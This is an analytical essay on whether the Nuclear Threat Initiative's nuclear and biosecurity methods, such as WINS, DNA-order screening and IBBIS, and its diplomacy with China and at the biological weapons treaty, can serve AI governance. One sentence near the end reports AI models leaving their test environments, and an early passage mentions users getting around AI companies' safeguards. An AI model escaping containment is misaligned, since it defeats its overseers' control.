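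In *NTI President Charles B. Curtis Speaks*, Curtis recalled that the association immediately asked a group of its fellows to study the idea. A committee from the association, NTI and the US Department of Energy then held workshops and wrote a business plan. NTI committed $3 million, the Department of Energy promised to match it, and Norway pledged an initial $100,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *World Institute for Nuclear Security launched*. WINS opened in Vienna in September 2008 as an independent organization answering to its members, who could discuss sensitive information openly among themselves.

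The Forum's group on evaluation practice is a partial equivalent of WINS. It brings together people who do the same job in rival organizations and countries, but they may discuss only public information, so they cannot have the kind of conversation WINS was set up to allow. For example, staff at two AI companies could not use the group to compare how users had got around their safeguards unless both companies had already published the details.

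A professional body would also fill less of a gap among the leading AI developers, which already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum. NTI called WINS the first organization of its kind. Academic laboratories that make biological tools would probably gain more from a professional body, because many of them have no biosecurity expert to consult. But NTI and its partners would have to persuade scientists to see safeguards as part of their profession, which was easier with people whose job was already security.

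### Standards with industry

NTI's work on synthetic DNA is the closest parallel to its AI work. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus. A supplier can reduce the risk by comparing each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and by checking who the customer is and why they want the DNA. According to NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*, synthesis was becoming cheaper and spreading around the world, which made misuse more likely. Suppliers that screened orders also bore a cost that others avoided.

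NTI commissioned a paper on the problem for the launch of BIRRI in October 2018, and a BIRRI working group took it up in 2019. NTI published a joint report with the World Economic Forum in 2020 and continued the work as part of BIRRI. The two organizations also convened a consortium of experts from industry, universities, government and civil society, which had reached its third annual meeting by May 2022. With the consortium's help, NTI | bio wrote the Common Mechanism, free screening software that lets small suppliers check orders at low cost.

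When IBBIS launched in February 2024 under Piers Millett, it took over the project. NTI raised the money for IBBIS's first operating costs from philanthropists. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the charity Founders Pledge gave a $3 million launch grant, and IBBIS had about ten staff. The site is a weak source, but the amount is plausible for an organization of that size.

NTI gave the suppliers a tool as well as a rule to follow. It worked with the companies before it created IBBIS, so IBBIS opened with a product and some prospective users. This approach carried over to AI, along with many of the people. NTI planned the Forum's second meeting as part of BIRRI's annual meeting, and Millett is a member of the Forum. NTI's software for checking protein design targets resembles the Common Mechanism in that a developer or supplier could adopt either tool without writing its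 own.

The Forum may also take as long to develop as IBBIS, which launched five years and four months after BIRRI. Counting from its planning meeting in January 2024, the Forum would then become independent in about May 2029, two or three years later than NTI hoped.

### Access to ministers

NTI's earlier successes depended on knowing people in senior positions. Nunn knew Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, from his years in the Senate and first mentioned the bank to him when they sat together at a dinner in Washington. Other staff brought more recent contacts. Scott Roecker, who took over the Global Dialogue in 2022, had been deputy to the chief American negotiator at the 2016 nuclear summit, according to NTI (2022).

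There is much less evidence of such access for AI. The Forum's first meeting included policymakers and people from multilateral institutions, but NTI's notice doesn't give their names or ranks. The Forum's published members are mainly experts. Kimberly Budil, who spoke at FutureSafe's 2025 event, is the head of a national laboratory, not a minister. NTI took its own experts and former senior American officials to Beijing to discuss fail-safe reviews. Former officials can carry messages and speak more freely than serving ones, but they cannot make promises for their government.

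Ministers may still have attended, because NTI's notices tend to name speakers and organizations and might not list a minister in the audience. A tabletop exercise, in which participants work through an invented crisis, would be a better test of whether NTI's AI work reaches ministers, because it requires senior people to make decisions. The exercise that the evaluation group has planned will not settle this, as its participants will come from organizations that test AI models. For now, NTI can show that its AI work reaches diplomats and experts in several countries, but not that it reaches ministers.

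### Washington and the biological weapons treaty

In 2025 the US government asked for public comments on the AI Action Plan that President Donald Trump had ordered that January. NTI responded that safeguards for AI in biology should be a priority, and presented its advice as a way to maintain and extend American leadership in AI. This was a sensible approach to an administration that cared more about leadership than about safety rules. Anyone could comment, so the response shows what NTI wanted but isn't evidence of special influence.

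NTI approached the BWC more directly. In August 2025 it held two side events in Geneva while the treaty's members were meeting, according to NTI (2025). The first, on August 13, presented the Forum's statement. At the second, on August 19, NTI launched *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a report on how countries could show that their research was peaceful. NTI had also discussed safeguards for AI in biology at another lunchtime session there, according to its *BWC Side Event*.

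On September 23, five weeks after the second August event, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to strengthen the treaty, and he proposed a verification system that would use AI. The United States had opposed verification mechanisms for more than two decades. NTI called the plan promising and wrote that it had long supported the approach, citing its work on machine learning and nuclear proliferation.

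Others were less impressed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a blog about chemical and biological weapons, points out that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research organization, saw more value in the speech, because high-level attention from a reluctant country might give the talks momentum, especially as Russia had also sent positive signals. It thought the chance to export American AI might keep the administration interested, but warned that a president who likes quick deals might lose patience with the slow BWC negotiations.

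The technical difficulty is at least as serious. AI could search scientific papers, trade records and company websites for unusual patterns, but the same equipment and organisms can serve vaccine research or a weapons program. A suspicious pattern would therefore only justify further investigation, and the BWC has no inspectors to carry it out. NTI's nuclear smuggling project had a similar limit, because others had to investigate the leads it found. NTI's report on transparency may matter more than its support for the speech, because the report covers how states would gather information and what institutions they would need.

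### Working with China

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026. Wormuth, in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*, asked them for four things:

- joint steps against the misuse of biology, including mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, and shared practices for evaluating and safeguarding AI in biology
- a lasting dialogue on nuclear risks, at a time when AI was changing deterrence
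- support for regular fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state
- practical cooperation against nuclear and radiological terrorism

The list summarizes NTI's programs well, and Wormuth mentioned AI or new technology in explaining all four items. It would also require less of governments than a treaty, because each could order its own fail-safe review or pass its own screening law without inspecting the other.

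On the day of the summit, NTI also published a commentary, *Perception, Not Capability, May Drive AI-Bioweapons Risks*. According to the summary on NTI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the summit was a chance to start filling a leadership vacuum on AI, particularly on bioweapons. The title points to a familiar problem in arms control, where a government that believes its rival is using AI to design weapons may secretly begin similar work, whether or not the rival's tools are effective. If so, shared evaluations could help even before anyone knows how dangerous the models are, because they would give both sides the same evidence.

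The Wire China reported that after the summit both governments signaled interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to hold further official talks. American media listed three AI topics on the agenda: unexpected behavior, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The misuse topic is close to NTI's concern about biological tools, but many organizations had raised it, and nothing suggests that either president took it from NTI.

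According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the U.S. and Chinese governments each still want their companies to have the best AI models but fear what those models could do, and neither has a comprehensive plan for managing both. Three major American developers have reported "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its model on their models' outputs. Companies that worry about copying will be careful about what they tell foreign colleagues, even on safety. NTI's working group with Concordia AI avoids this problem by keeping to public information.

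NTI has tried to show that American voters would support cooperation with China. In a YouGov poll it commissioned with ReThink Media, a nonprofit that helps advocacy groups with communications, 85 percent of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. Nearly 80 percent thought working with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served national security, a view with support across party lines.

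Those figures probably overstate how much voters would give up for cooperation, because it is easy to support reducing catastrophic risk when the question mentions no trade-off. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Americans were also three times as likely to think China was ahead as to think the United States was, though many were unsure. The two polls do not contradict each other, since people can want to win a race and also want rules for it. But neither shows what voters prefer when a safety agreement might slow American companies, which a politician would want to know.

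### Where the nuclear model fits badly

The heads of AI companies often compare their technology to nuclear weapons, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has cited the IAEA as a model for regulating it. A Russian-language essay in Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, explains why the comparison can mislead. Its points also apply to NTI, because each of NTI's nuclear methods relied on a feature of nuclear technology that AI mostly lacks.

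States developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, so an official at the Global Dialogue could return home and propose a change that the government had the power to make. Private companies with strong commercial motives build most advanced AI, so a minister who agreed to restrict a model would still need a law or the company's consent. NTI therefore has to convene both governments and companies, and the companies have less reason to attend.

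Inspectors can weigh and track uranium, and the uranium bank works partly because fuel that leaves it is used up in a reactor. A published AI model can be copied any number of times at almost no cost, and nobody can count or recall the copies. NTI's nuclear security index could compare 175 countries and Taiwan because they had material and facilities to guard, so a similar ranking for AI would need a different basis.

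The usual suggestion is to control computer chips. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with strong enough regulation could have powerful chips. This might work for companies that build large models, which need many chips. It would do little about biological design tools, many of which university teams build with modest resources.

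The pace of AI development may be the hardest difference for a group that works by consensus. NTI estimates that OpenAI releases about one model every six weeks. At that rate, the company would release more than 100 models in the 13 years that the uranium bank took, and about 26 in the three years that WINS took. An agreement that named particular models would soon be out of date, so an agreement would have to cover a whole class of models or set out how to test them.

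The essayist also thinks AI has had no shock like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Recent reports of AI models leaving their test environments alarmed Washington, but the incidents caused no widespread harm and had little effect on most people's lives. That may help explain why heads of state came to the nuclear summits while NTI's AI meetings have mostly drawn specialists.

The record of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is less impressive than it looks. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programs under heavy American pressure, Israel bombed Iraq's and Syria's, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped partly because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built weapons anyway. If pressure and cost were much of the reason countries stopped, meetings and voluntary pledges may deserve less credit than NTI's history suggests, and copying them for AI would achieve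 less than supporters of the idea expect.

These objections are weakest in nuclear security, the field where NTI began. Governments own their nuclear command systems and can decide what software goes into them, so officials can directly carry out a fail-safe review of AI in those systems.

### The reply from biology

The objection that NTI's experience doesn't suit AI applies to its nuclear programs but not to NTI | bio, which had faced all of these difficulties before it worked on AI. Companies and universities do most biological research. Organisms copy themselves, so a thief needs only a small sample, and no inspector can establish how much of a virus a country has. NTI started BIRRI because the science was moving faster than governments could regulate it.

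This is a good reply, and the DNA screening work supports it. That work is a better precedent for AI than the uranium bank. Private suppliers sold DNA synthesis around the world, and NTI had no treaty or government mandate to rely on, but within about five years there was free screening software and an independent body to maintain it.

But it also shows how limited success in such a field can be. Suppliers can ignore the software, and NTI was still asking governments to make screening mandatory in May 2026, almost eight years after BIRRI began. NTI's biology staff have had to work without the advantages of the nuclear field and have not found a complete substitute for them.

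DNA screening also has an advantage that much of AI lacks, because a supplier can refuse an order no matter how the customer designed the sequence. Someone who has downloaded a design tool or a language model can use it without going back to the developer. NTI's methods should therefore work best where someone with an AI-generated design needs a company to make something, and the supplier's check will matter more as the tools become easier to copy. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could also ask who the customer is and what the experiment is for, much as DNA suppliers already do.
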